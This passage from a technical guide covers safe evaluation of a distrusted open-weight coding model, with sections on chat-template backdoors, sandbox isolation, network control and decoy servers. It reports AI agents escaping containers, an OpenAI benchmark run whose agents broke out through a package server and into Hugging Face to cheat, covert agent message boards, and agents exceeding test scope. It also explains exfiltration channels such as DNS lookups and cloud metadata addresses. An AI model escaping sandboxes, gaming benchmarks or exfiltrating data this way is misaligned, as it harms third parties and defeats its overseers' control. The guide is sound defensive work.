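Scanners are a poor guide to whether the code is hostile. Siddiq and colleagues ran several on the files that can execute during loading. Bandit, which looks for insecure programming habits, flagged 7.7 percent of the Hugging Face repositories, but most of its findings were minor, such as checks that a program may skip. YARA, which searches for signatures of known malware, flagged 7 percent, but more than four fifths of its matches were for a harmless 3D graphics format. Four of the tools used to check uploads on Hugging Face, including ModelScan, reported nothing in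 this code. They mainly look for dangerous content in saved model files, so a clean result from them is weak evidence that the accompanying Python files are safe.

### The chat template and the software that runs the model

Even a package with safetensors weights and no Python files normally has a chat template, which is a small script. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that changing this script can give a model a backdoor while leaving its weights untouched. The researchers tested 18 models with four inference engines, the programs that run a model and return its answers. When the trigger was present, the models' accuracy on factual questions fell from 90 to 15 percent on average. Without it, they answered normally. The researchers uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, whose scans raised no warning, and later removed the models. They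 reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models at home, but neither company had committed to a fix when the paper came out.

Fogel and colleagues assume that the original developer is honest and that somebody else altered the file before passing it on. A user can then compare the template with the developer's official one. The hospital laboratory presumes that the developer is hostile, so it cannot trust the official template and has to read it. This is feasible because a template is readable text of at most a few hundred lines. In April 2026, the 1.8 million Hugging Face files in GGUF, a format that packs the weights and template together, contained only 3,130 different templates.

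The inference engine can have faults of its own. In 2024 a researcher found that llama-cpp-python, a popular engine, let a chat template run code on the user's computer, and the maintainers released a fix. The laboratory should therefore install the engine's latest version before opening any files. Such a fix protects the computer but not the text that the model reads.

### What a hash and a signature prove

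The hashes are worth recording even when the developer is the suspect, because they identify exactly which files the evaluator tested. If the developer replaces the weights a month later, the hospitals can see from the hashes that the laboratory's report does not cover the new ones.

A developer can use a secret key to add a digital signature to a file, showing where it came from. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file was signed with that secret key and has not changed since. Hugging Face supports signatures on uploads and says that they guarantee a file's origin but not its safety. Even the origin is uncertain if somebody has stolen the key. The site's "verified" badges also concern an organisation's identity and do not reflect a security check.

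A distrusted developer's signature is most useful after the laboratory has found a fault. Suppose the model writes a login page that lets strangers in, and the package has the developer's valid signature. Nobody without the signing key could have altered the files after the developer signed them, so the laboratory no longer has to suspect the download site. The fault could still be an accident or come from poisoned training data. Many packages lack this evidence. Fogel and colleagues note that people share GGUF files without signatures or any record of who has handled them.

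### An intake procedure

The steps below combine the advice in these studies with the isolation that malware laboratories use. The order matters because each step makes the next one safer.

1. Choose one exact version and record the hash of every file in it, including the small ones. Siddiq and colleagues recommend fixing the version, since loading software may otherwise fetch whatever the developer uploaded most recently. Check the hashes again before each load, in case somebody has replaced a file on the laboratory's own disk.

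2. Put the files in quarantine, on a machine with no passwords, patient records or shared folders, and don't load the model yet.

3. Scan everything with an antivirus program, a pickle scanner and a tool that analyses Python code. A warning is a reason to stop and look. A clean result is weak evidence, especially if the developer could have run the same scanners.

4. Keep the weights only in a format that holds data. If the package has both pickle and safetensors versions, discard the pickle files and note this in the report, because nothing guarantees that the two contain the same numbers. If there is only a pickle version, open it with a restricted loader in a disposable virtual machine, save the numbers as safetensors and throw the virtual machine away.

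5. Leave "trust_remote_code" off. Standard libraries eventually add support for many popular designs, so a newer version of the library may run the model without the developer's code. If none does, a programmer has to read that code and run it only in isolation, or the laboratory can turn the model down.

6. Have a person read the chat template and the settings. The reader should be able to explain why each part is there, and should pay particular attention to any text that the template adds to the conversation by itself.

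7. Load the model for the first time with no network connection, and record any attempt to make one. Some ordinary libraries check for updates when they start, so an attempt does not prove that the package is hostile. The laboratory can load a model it trusts with the same software and see whether the same attempts appear.

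## Separating the model from the computers around it

Once the hospital laboratory has opened the package safely, it can test the coding assistant on some work, using a setup with four parts. The model server holds the weights and computes each token. The evaluation program runs the test and scores the results. The sandbox runs the model's commands, and the results store keeps the logs and scores. All four could run on one computer, but a hostile model that took control of that computer would have the test questions, the passwords and the evidence.

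### The path of one command

Inspect, a free evaluation program from UK AISI, keeps these parts separate. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, Inspect sits outside the sandbox and sends commands into it when the model requests them. For example, if the laboratory asks the model to repair an appointment calendar and the model requests a run of the calendar's automatic tests, Inspect sends the test command into the sandbox.

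1. Inspect sends the task and the list of available tools to the model server.
2. The model server returns a text that requests the command for running the tests.
3. Inspect detects the request and passes the command into the sandbox.
4. The sandbox runs the tests, along with any code the assistant has added, and returns whatever they print.
5. Inspect writes the command and its output to the results store, adds the output to the conversation and starts the next round.

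In its developer documentation, Anthropic defines a security boundary as something that separates components with different trust levels. The laboratory has to trust the evaluation program most, and the command crosses a boundary each time it enters or leaves that program. At step 2, the program receives text from a distrusted model and should only search it for requests. At step 3, the program sends the command to a place where the command may do almost anything. At step 4, the program receives the output of possibly hostile code. The last boundary protects the results store, which should accept records only from the evaluation program, since a model that could write to the store could improve its own scores.

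The evaluation group METR puts the main boundary in the same place on its testing platform, Hawk, between the evaluation program and the sandbox. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes the evaluation program as the trusted process. That program makes all the calls to the model, and the sandbox never receives the credentials for them.

A sandbox isolates only the work the evaluation program sends to it. *Sandboxing*, AISI's manual for Inspect, warns that a tool's code still runs in the evaluation program. If a programmer at the laboratory writes a tool that opens any file the model names, and forgets to route it through the sandbox, the model can read files on the laboratory's own machine. AISI also expects that sandboxed agents may one day attack Inspect's own code through injection, meaning input that a program wrongly treats as instructions. The machine that runs the evaluation program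 should therefore hold nothing valuable that the test doesn't need.

The evaluation program could also run inside the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how the company first built its desktop assistant Cowork this way, with the whole agent loop in a virtual machine, so that no program outside had the authority to grant the agent an exception. But Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the loop outside and left code execution inside. Evaluators have another reason to keep the program outside, which is that a log written there is harder for the model to change.

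### The model server needs isolation too

The arrangement so far protects the laboratory from the model's commands but does not restrict the model server. AISI notes that switching off the sandbox's network does not restrict the evaluation program or the model provider. METR leaves its evaluation program's network open because the program has to reach the models and install packages. An open network makes sense if another company runs the model on its own machines and sends back only text.

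The hospital laboratory runs the model itself, so it opens the distrusted package on its own model server. Hostile code in the package's program files would run there, and so would code that exploited a flaw in the inference engine. A sandbox around the assistant's commands would not stop either. Such code could copy every test question, or replace the model's answers whenever it recognised a test. The laboratory downloaded the weights partly to keep the developer from controlling the test, and such code would give the developer back some of that control.

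The server and the sandbox should also run on separate machines. If they share one, an agent that escapes the sandbox may be able to alter the weights or settings, and later tests would no longer be of the model whose hashes the laboratory recorded.

Dyff, an open-source evaluation platform, sandboxes both the containers that run the model and those that score its answers, according to *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025). It gives untrusted workloads almost no network access, limits their running time and computing resources, and provides read-only copies of the data they need. The laboratory's model server only has to accept questions from the evaluation program and return answers, so it doesn't need passwords, patient records or access to the results store.

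### What each kind of isolation shares with the host

The kernel is the core of an operating system. A program must use a system call, which is a request to the kernel, to open a file or a network connection. Code that takes over a kernel controls everything that runs on it. The main kinds of isolation differ in how directly they let untrusted code interact with the host's kernel.

| Isolation | What untrusted code shares with the host | Main costs |
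|---|---|---|
| Container | The kernel and the hardware | Cheap and quick to start, but relies on careful configuration |
| User-space kernel | The hardware, and the kernel only indirectly | Programs fail if they need a feature it lacks |
| Virtual machine | The hardware and the hypervisor, the software that divides it among virtual machines | Slower to start, uses more memory, hard to observe from outside |
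| Dedicated machine | No hardware or kernel, only the connections that people set up | A whole computer, which somebody has to wipe afterwards |

A container is a group of programs to which the host's kernel gives a separate view of files, users and network. Containers are popular because they start quickly and run most software unchanged. But their system calls go to the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let code escape. A careless setting can do the same. Rabin and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 76 percent of containers made with Docker, the best-known container software, ran with elevated privileges.

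A user-space kernel is an ordinary program that sits between the container and the host's kernel. The best-known one, gVisor, reimplements much of Linux from scratch. When a program in the sandbox requests its own process number, gVisor looks the number up in its own list and returns it without passing the request to the host's kernel. Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox* describes the protection more cautiously, saying that gVisor handles most system calls and limits direct access to the host's kernel.

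METR's *Isolation Levels* notes that some controls locked in an ordinary container appear open from inside gVisor, which can mislead evaluators. These controls are imitations that don't affect the host. METR advises evaluators to judge an escape by whether the model reached the host.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so code that takes over that kernel is still inside the virtual machine. The gVisor project, whose product competes with small virtual machines, says in *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* that these machines use a lot of memory while idle and start slowly. METR lists more specific drawbacks. One of its two types of virtual machine can't run the sandbox built into the Chromium browser, and by default neither type runs old 32-bit programs, which a hospital may still have. METR also measured the slowdown from recording every program that starts in the other type. On half a processor,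 a loop that started one program after another managed about 35 starts a second with recording and about 410 without it.

Isolation also makes it harder for the laboratory to see what happens inside. Anthropic's business customers found that their security software showed Cowork's virtual machine only as one opaque process. Anthropic now lets them retrieve logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

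The standard components Anthropic uses, hypervisors and gVisor, have been dependable, while a network filter it wrote itself failed in its most serious incident. This is a reason for a small laboratory to use well-tested isolation software and write as little of its own as possible.

### Graphics processors

Large models need graphics processors (GPUs) to run at a useful speed, which makes the model server harder to isolate than the sandbox. On METR's platform, Hawk, neither gVisor nor the virtual machines can use a GPU. At its strict isolation level, Hawk normally rejects tasks that need one. If the evaluator overrides this, Hawk runs the part that needs the GPU in an ordinary container on the host's kernel.

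This is a limit of METR's platform, but not of every platform. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* recommends its sandboxes for GPU-heavy work and for processing large models from third parties. An evaluator who rents GPUs should check which kind of isolation comes with them.

If a task needs a GPU and also runs untrusted code, METR suggests cutting off the internet, watching the run more closely, having a person approve actions, or using dedicated hardware. Dedicated hardware is the simplest option for the hospital laboratory, which can reserve a whole machine with all its GPUs for the model server and wipe it when the tests end. Hostile code that took over the kernel would then find little except the model and the current test questions. The cost rises with model size. AISI's 2026 Engineering Playbook devotes one of its five parts to running the largest open-weight models, which it describes as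 supercomputer-scale work.

### Grading a test on three axes

Few laboratories have the resources to use the strongest isolation for every test. AISI's sandboxing protocol, published with its toolkit, helps them choose how much to use for each test by grading isolation on three axes. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model can use and whether it can run code. Host isolation keeps the model from escaping to the host or damaging it. Network isolation controls what the model can reach outside the sandbox, including the internet.

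Evaluators can write the grades as a short code. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of sandboxing products, uses T0.H2.N2 for an organisation that runs untrusted code, such as Python written by an AI agent, on trusted infrastructure that it does not share. The comparison excludes attacks between customers of a shared service, so a laboratory that rents part of a shared machine would need further evidence.

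The hospital laboratory might grade two of its tests, one in which the assistant answers written questions about secure programming and one in which it repairs the appointment calendar.

| Axis | Question-and-answer test | Agent test with code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Strictest level: no tools, and the program stores answers only as text | Loose: the assistant can run commands and edit files, because the test is about how it does so |
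| Host | Low: the model has no commands to run | High: a container inside a virtual machine, restored from a clean snapshot for each run |
| Network | Strictest level: no access | No access, or a short allow-list if the task requires one |

These grades describe what the model can do through its tools. Because the laboratory distrusts the package, it has to grade the model server separately, and the server needs strong host and network isolation in both tests. With a package it trusted, the laboratory could run the first test on almost any computer.

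The first test can also turn into the second without anybody noticing. If the questions ask for short programs and the laboratory runs the model's code to check it, scoring needs a sandbox as strong as the one for the agent test.

AISI's toolkit came out in 2025 with three plugins. One uses Docker containers and is the easiest to start with. Another uses Kubernetes, software that manages many containers at once, for more complicated environments. The third uses Proxmox virtual machines for high-risk tests. METR, the evaluation company Apollo Research and the US government's CAISI have adopted parts of the toolkit. Inspect also has a "local" setting with no sandbox. METR's platform doesn't allow this setting at any isolation level, because it would give the model's commands access to the evaluation program's files and credentials.

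When AISI released the toolkit, it was mainly concerned that agents might damage its systems by accident, and it was still researching defences against models that attack their sandboxes. A laboratory that presumes the developer is hostile should therefore lean towards stricter grades than it would for the same test of a trusted model. It could also copy the rule in METR's strict level that a test cannot start if any required protection is missing.

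Strict grades of isolation do not hide who is running the test. An agent in a sandbox at UK AISI worked out which organisation was testing it, even after engineers had added a layer meant to conceal this.

### Checking what a sandbox exposes

A setting that looks strict may not work as intended, so the laboratory should test the sandbox before putting the assistant inside. Rabin and colleagues made SandboxEval for this purpose. Its 51 short Python programs each try one thing that malicious code might do.

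| What the programs try | Number of tests | Result on Dyff |
|---|---|---|
| Learn about the system, its folders and its files | 19 | Many succeeded |
| Change files, folders and permissions | 17 | Code could write in only two system folders |
| Contact the outside world, for example by email or cloud storage | 8 | Dyff blocked all of them |
| Do damage, for example fill the disk or shut the machine down | 7 | Dyff blocked all of them |

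Most of the information the programs obtained was harmless, such as the time zone, and concerned only the container. But the programs could also read settings that included keys and network addresses, which led to a review of whether the container needed them. When Rabin and colleagues ran the tests on a researcher's laptop, every attempt to contact the outside world succeeded, as did the attempt to shut the machine down. The team had seen researchers run code from models on such laptops with few or no protections.

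For the riskier tests, Rabin and colleagues used a harmless substitute. For instance, they checked whether the code had permission to change a file, but did not change it. A "blocked" result is therefore partly an inference about what would have happened if the code had attempted the real action. A useful rule for such cases, from *AI Code Sandboxes*, is to report an inconclusive test as inconclusive and never count it as a pass.

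The hospital laboratory can run SandboxEval in an afternoon, both on the model server and in the sandbox. The suite finds access that somebody failed to block, but it does not measure whether a skilled attacker could get past the restrictions that are in place.

### Whether a model can break out

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can break out of containers. Ten of the eleven researchers work at AISI. In their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, the model works in a container inside a virtual machine, and the researchers hide a short secret text in the virtual machine, outside the container. A model that can report the text has escaped from the container, but the virtual machine still keeps it from reaching the real host.

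Each of the 18 tasks contains a publicly known kind of weakness, included deliberately. The researchers told the models to escape but did not tell them what the weakness was. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

| Model | Successful attempts across all tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% |
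| GPT-OSS-120B (open-weight) | 16% |

None of these models solved the hardest tasks, which AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* estimates would take an experienced professional an hour or two. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts. However, it could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times as many as the earlier models, and those models had also done better with more tokens. The extra tokens may therefore account for part of the improvement.

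The results overstate the danger to a well-kept container, because the researchers planted a weakness in every task, told the models to get out, and had nobody watching for an attack. They are more relevant to a container with a known fault, which the laboratory may not notice. Inspect checks at the start that Docker is recent enough to have the features it needs, but not that anyone has installed the security updates. Models also found four ways out that the benchmark's designers had not intended.

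The open-weight model in the table did worst, but a poor score on public tasks does not show that a laboratory can test an open-weight model safely. A hostile developer could have trained its model in advance to exploit a particular weakness, perhaps one that nobody else knows. Knowing the weakness can help a model. When the researchers told two models what it was, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about twice as often on the hard tasks, although GPT-5 gained little once it had a large budget.

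The longer runs also showed that attempts to escape can crash the sandbox. In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, the sandbox had stopped responding. The hospital laboratory should treat a crash as a possible attack and examine the machine before restoring the clean snapshot.

Marchand and colleagues conclude that Docker containers are not enough by default. They cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends at least a virtual machine, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges. NVIDIA also advises developers of AI agents to use virtualization to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's. A newer benchmark, safety-research's *AgentEscapeBench*, covers more kinds of sandbox, including Firecracker, which makes small virtual machines. It checks every escape on a fresh virtual machine, so the score doesn't depend on a machine the model has controlled.

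A model may also be able to escape a virtual machine. famesystems reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, did so repeatedly in a researcher's tests, partly through previously unknown flaws. If the assistant might be that capable, the laboratory should run the sandbox's virtual machine on a dedicated computer, separate from the model server and the results store.

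## Controlling the network

Even on a dedicated computer, the hospital laboratory's assistant can leak whatever it reads if that computer can send data out. If the assistant knows a password and can request a web page, it can put the password in the request without escaping from its virtual machine. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, published by the cloud company Vercel, argues that untrusted code needs only one network path that the security design failed to consider. If no such path exists, a stolen password stays on the test machine, however hostile the model is. The network also carries data in, including instructions from the developer and web pages that contain a trigger.

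### Four ways to connect a test

Suppose the assistant has to repair the appointment calendar and needs a date library from a public package index, a site where programmers get ready-made software. The laboratory can control the assistant's network access with an air gap, a firewall, an allow-list or simulated services.

An air-gapped network has no outside connection, so people carry files in and out on a drive. Everything the test needs has to be on the isolated side, including the model server and its GPUs. This rules out hosted models and rented cloud machines.

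To block all outbound traffic, a laboratory leaves the machines connected but sets a firewall to discard everything the sandbox tries to send. Staff can still start tests and read results from their desks, but the protection depends on a software rule that somebody can get wrong.

With an allow-list, the sandbox sends its requests to a proxy, a program that forwards requests for permitted sites and refuses the rest. The proxy must run outside the sandbox so that the model cannot rewrite its rules. Docker's *Network policies* describes such a proxy for web requests, combined with a block on other types of connection. Docker advises against relying on it as the only layer of security.

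Simulated services imitate the package index and other sites on a private network, as INetSim does for malware.

| Arrangement | What the test can measure | What can still get out | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Coding, code review and the use of local tools | Whatever people carry out, such as logs and the model's code | No live pages, and staff must copy in every package beforehand |
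| No outbound traffic | The same work, plus attempts to connect if the firewall logs them | Name lookups and requests to cloud management addresses or internal services, if the rule misses them; exported results | No live pages, and downloads fail unless staff prepared them |
| Allow-list through a proxy | Work that needs real packages or documentation | Anything that a permitted site accepts or passes on; exported results | Low if the task needs only the listed sites |
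| Simulated services | What the model does, and tries to send, when it seems to be online | Exported results, and much more if the private network has a gap | Depends on how good the imitations are |

A laboratory can combine these arrangements, for example by running simulated services behind an air gap.

### Channels that are easy to miss

Before a program contacts a site, it looks up the site's address on a name server. If that server doesn't have the address, it can forward the query to a server run by the domain's owner. A program can therefore send the owner a password by looking up a name that contains it, even if a firewall blocks the connection that would normally follow. A name can have at most 253 characters, so a password fits into one lookup, but a patient database would take a huge number. The laboratory can close this channel by using a name server that resolves only the names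 of machines inside the test and never forwards queries.

Package downloads can let data out of the sandbox, because every request for a package sends some text and many public indexes accept uploads from anyone with an account. Organisations often put an internal package service between the sandbox and the internet, which fetches packages and keeps copies. The sandbox then has no direct internet connection, but it can still reach a machine that has one. Copying the necessary packages in advance to a server with no internet connection is safer, though this works only if the laboratory knows what the task will need.

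On a rented cloud machine, a program can usually query an internal address for the machine's settings and sometimes for temporary credentials to the customer's account. These requests never cross the public internet, so a rule that blocks only internet traffic does not stop them. If the credentials carry enough permissions, a model might be able to change the network rules that confine it.

Exported results remain a channel under every arrangement, because evaluators have to take results out to learn anything. A log can include text the model wrote for whoever reads it, and a programmer may later run the model's code on a connected machine.

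### METR's network settings

METR's platform, Hawk, gives each sandbox a closed network by default. According to METR, a new sandbox can reach only the cluster's own name server, which does not resolve outside names, and the other containers in the same test. Hawk also blocks the cloud management addresses, the private network around the cluster, and the sandboxes of other tests, and a task cannot lift these blocks. For tests of hacking ability, METR requires the closed default unless the agreed scope includes outside systems.

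What a task may request depends on the isolation level. METR recommends the strict level for every test that can run on it.

| Setting | Standard level | Strict level |
|---|---|---|
| Who can open the network | The task's author, in the task's own files | The person who configures the evaluation |
| Access to single sites | By name, in some cases with a pattern that covers many names | By exact name only, on the two usual ports for web traffic |
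| Access to the whole internet | One line in the task's files | One explicit entry in the evaluation's settings |
| A container that holds answers or hidden tests | The author can cut it off from every network, even while the agent's container is online | The same option |
| Web search on the model provider's servers | Outside the sandbox's control | Hawk can refuse it if the platform's operator has switched on that restriction |

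At the standard level, whoever wrote the task decides what network access the sandbox gets. A laboratory that borrows a ready-made task might overlook the line in it that connects the sandbox to the whole internet. At the strict level, a task with such a line does not start unless the evaluator has granted access, and the evaluator's list of allowed sites replaces the task's own.

By default, a strict sandbox reaches its permitted sites through a proxy that accepts only the types of request that normally fetch something. For example, an agent can copy a project from the code-sharing site GitHub but cannot upload changes to it. If a site requires a password, the proxy can add it to the request, so the password is never in the sandbox. The proxy logs the requests it forwards and many of those it refuses, although METR warns that the log can lose records. If the evaluator opens the whole internet,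 some of Hawk's sandboxes bypass the proxy, so it doesn't log their requests.

None of this stops an agent from hiding data in the address of a page it requests from a permitted site. The laboratory therefore has to consider who could read those requests, and it should keep every site that the distrusted developer controls off the list, including the one with the model's documentation. One of Hawk's virtual machines also shuts down after about eight gigabytes of total traffic, which would interrupt the theft of a very large dataset but not of a password.

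A permitted site could also recognise the evaluator, because all outbound traffic from a Hawk installation comes from one public address. A hostile site that recognised the address could show the evaluator harmless pages.

Some companies run web search or code execution on their own servers for the models they host. METR advises evaluators to treat such a tool as network access and leave it off in high-risk tests, unless the test is about the tool. The hospital laboratory hosts the assistant itself, but the advice would apply if it used a model hosted by one of these companies to help with scoring.

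Hawk does not yet test the network isolation automatically before a run. METR asks evaluators to generate the final settings and check that they allow only the intended sites, looking especially for entries that open the whole internet. When the proxy is in use, the allow-list is in the proxy's policy and the list in the sandbox's settings is empty, so an evaluator who checks only the sandbox's settings could mistake an open sandbox for a closed one. METR also recommends a small run first, but even a strict run will start with an unwise entry on the allow-list.

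These guarantees apply to Hawk's default sandboxes and may not hold on Docker or another provider. The hospital laboratory could also check the live sandbox by running SandboxEval's network programs in it before giving the model access.

### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment through a package service and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents find and exploit software vulnerabilities, on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. It had reduced the models' refusals to measure their full ability. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the test setup as "a highly isolated environment" whose only network access was for installing packages.

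The sandboxes installed packages through Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own machines. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that Artifactory had internet access so that it could download packages. The agents exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in Artifactory and used its connection to reach other sites.

The agents went to Hugging Face because they inferred that it might store the benchmark's solutions. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers between July 11 and 13 and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets,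 apparently related to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark.

OpenAI's staff had noticed parts of the problem weeks earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised in Artifactory, and saw forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or grasp its significance |
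| June 27 | A monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 5 | Responders investigating an outage found that somebody had gained administrator control of Artifactory | OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed a shared credential and restricted requests; testing resumed on July 7 |
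| July 19–20 | An alert about unusual account activity led investigators to the agents and then to Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and blocked outbound traffic |

Repairs in early July closed the routes that responders knew about, but on July 8 agents again reached the internet through Artifactory, the package server. OpenAI had fixed particular faults in the server but left it connected to the internet. Without that connection, the agents would have had far less to gain from exploiting the next fault.

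Hugging Face discovered the intrusion independently, using an AI system that looks for unusual patterns in security logs. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew whose agents were responsible. The company first tried to investigate with hosted models, but their safety filters blocked the material. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which kept the attack data and the credentials in it from leaving the company. An evaluator who pastes a test log into a hosted model gives up that protection.

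Artifactory also connected sandboxes that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used one unsanctioned channel between July 7 and 13. Restoring a clean snapshot of a sandbox does not clean a service that many sandboxes share. On July 19, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports, agents running another internal model found key material left by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential. Material left on a shared server would also make the hospital laboratory's statistics unreliable, because the estimate of how many runs will catch a rare behaviour assumes that the runs are independent. The laboratory's package server should therefore be read-only for the sandboxes, and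 staff should restore it between tests.

After the discovery, OpenAI first denied all outbound traffic from this test environment and later removed Artifactory from it. Its new design has two separate layers of network control, around each sandbox and in the surrounding cluster. High-risk tests may no longer reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a cached service for specific needs. Other controls keep a compromised service from changing its own network rules. JFrog issued a fixed version of Artifactory, and its release notes credit OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities, according to Willison (2026).

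OpenAI was testing its own models, and nothing in these accounts suggests that anybody built them to attack Hugging Face. The models were stuck on hard problems. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The case is therefore evidence about containment, not about how a hostile developer's model would behave. A containment system that fails against models trying to cheat on a test is unlikely to hold against an equally capable model trained to escape.

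### What a cut connection hides

The hospital laboratory could prevent such incidents with an air gap, but it also wants to know whether the assistant would send patient data out if it could. In a disconnected sandbox, the model may never try, for example because it gets no response from the network and gives up, or because it concludes that it is being tested. An evaluator who sees no exfiltration behind an air gap has therefore learned little about whether the model would exfiltrate data if connected, although the results on code quality may still be sound.

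To make a hacking test realistic, UK AISI gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The test began on July 25, 2026, and the agents had to attack a simulated network. OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which among other things registered accounts with outside companies. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the activity within about an hour. It thinks the activity may have happened partly because nobody had told the agents how they could use the internet.

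Irregular, a security testing company, meant to run its test offline and told the models it was offline, but a configuration mistake left it connected to the internet. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain. A model attacked the real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise, and found and used credentials for it. Evaluators can avoid such coincidences by giving fictional sites names that end in ".test", which is reserved for testing. They should still check that the connection is closed, since the models in this test accepted the statement that it was offline.

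A live connection is hard to justify as a starting point for evaluating a distrusted model. The laboratory can begin by blocking all outbound traffic, then add a short allow-list for tasks that fail without network access. If it suspects that a web page contains a trigger, it can download the page on another machine and show the model the copy.

### Decoy destinations

A decoy destination is a simulated service built mainly to receive what the model sends. It lets the laboratory watch an attempt at exfiltration without losing anything. The laboratory could set one up for the calendar task as follows.

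1. Put the sandbox on a private network with a second virtual machine, and confirm from inside the sandbox that no outside site is reachable.
2. Set the name server to give the second machine's address for every outside name.
3. Let that machine accept uploads, record them in full and return a plausible confirmation.
4. Fill the sandbox with invented patient records, each containing a unique phrase, so that staff can find copied records in the log.
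5. Run the same task with a model the laboratory trusts, and compare the destinations.

The comparison filters out requests that ordinary software makes, as it did when the laboratory first loaded the model. If only the distrusted assistant uploads patient records while repairing a calendar, the laboratory has observed an exfiltration attempt but does not know the reason for it.

Logging refused requests is easier than running a decoy that accepts uploads, but it reveals less. Hawk's log shows the site and page that an agent tried to reach, but not the contents of an upload. An agent whose request fails may also stop before revealing what it would have sent. A decoy shows both the data and what the agent does after sending it.

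OpenAI is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research network. A common tripwire is a fake internal server that no real task uses, so any contact with it is suspicious. Such a server is better for triggering an automatic alarm than a decoy of a popular website, which an agent may have many legitimate reasons to visit.

Encryption makes decoys harder to build. A program that opens a secure connection checks the site's certificate, so the laboratory has to issue its own certificates and make the sandbox trust them. Hawk's proxy works similarly, and METR notes that browsers with their own certificate store refuse the connection. A capable agent can inspect the certificate and see that the site is an imitation.

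As in malware analysis, the imitation server cannot supply a reply that only the real server can produce. If the assistant waits for a code from the developer before it copies any records, the laboratory will see only its first message.

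## Limiting tools, secrets and outputs

A decoy server records what the assistant tries to send, but the hospital laboratory can also limit the information the assistant could send. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. The laboratory should give a model under test a tool only when it can't measure something it wants to measure without that tool.

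### Adding tools in stages

The laboratory can begin with text-only tests. The assistant answers questions, writes short programs and reviews code that the evaluation program pastes into the conversation, but no software carries out its requests. These tests can show whether it writes an insecure login page for one client or overlooks a security hole in a colleague's code. They are also inexpensive, so the laboratory can run many of them to look for rare behaviour. But they don't show what the assistant would do if it had access to tools or private data. For example, a hostile model that would forward a patient's record can say it wouldn't when the laboratory asks.

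The next stage adds simulated tools. When the assistant requests an action, a program returns an invented result without carrying the action out. The laboratory can then see whether the assistant tries to delete a log or email a patient list. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested models for sabotage in a simulated AI company.

A second language model can supply the invented results. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments that allowed cheating, then had another model make up the results of all the first model's tool calls. In these simulations, the first model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems, none of which existed. Several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same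 degree. This method saves the work of building each scenario, but the improvised results may contradict each other. The second model also reads text from a distrusted one, so the laboratory should run the second model on its own machines and give it no tools.

An evaluator can also simulate only the dangerous actions. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026), a security study of the open-source agent harness OpenClaw, did this for certain high-risk operations and intercepted network requests to outside servers. In the baseline tests, the researchers logged commands that reached outside the agent's folder but did not block them, so they could see the agent's natural behaviour. Leaving such commands unblocked would be too permissive for a distrusted model.

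Real tools inside the sandbox come last. A simulator can report that the tests passed, but only a real run shows whether the repaired appointment calendar works or what its installation script leaves behind. *SeClaw* (2026), a system for testing agents' security, starts each run in a fresh container with only the resources the task specifies, and destroys the container afterwards. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on Kubernetes, also gives sandboxes no permissions to manage the cluster they run on.

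Good results at one stage do not justify relaxing isolation at the next. A hostile model may behave well in the text-only stage because it has no chance to do anything else.

### An email-and-files test

Suppose the laboratory wants to know whether the assistant could manage a clinic's inbox. The assistant has to collect all requests for calendar changes in one file and answer the senders. The instructions forbid sending patient information outside the clinic, and one email, apparently from a supplier, asks for a list of patients. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 agent tasks that similarly place safety rules inside ordinary work. The laboratory could adapt this arrangement as follows.

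| Status | What it covers |
|---|---|
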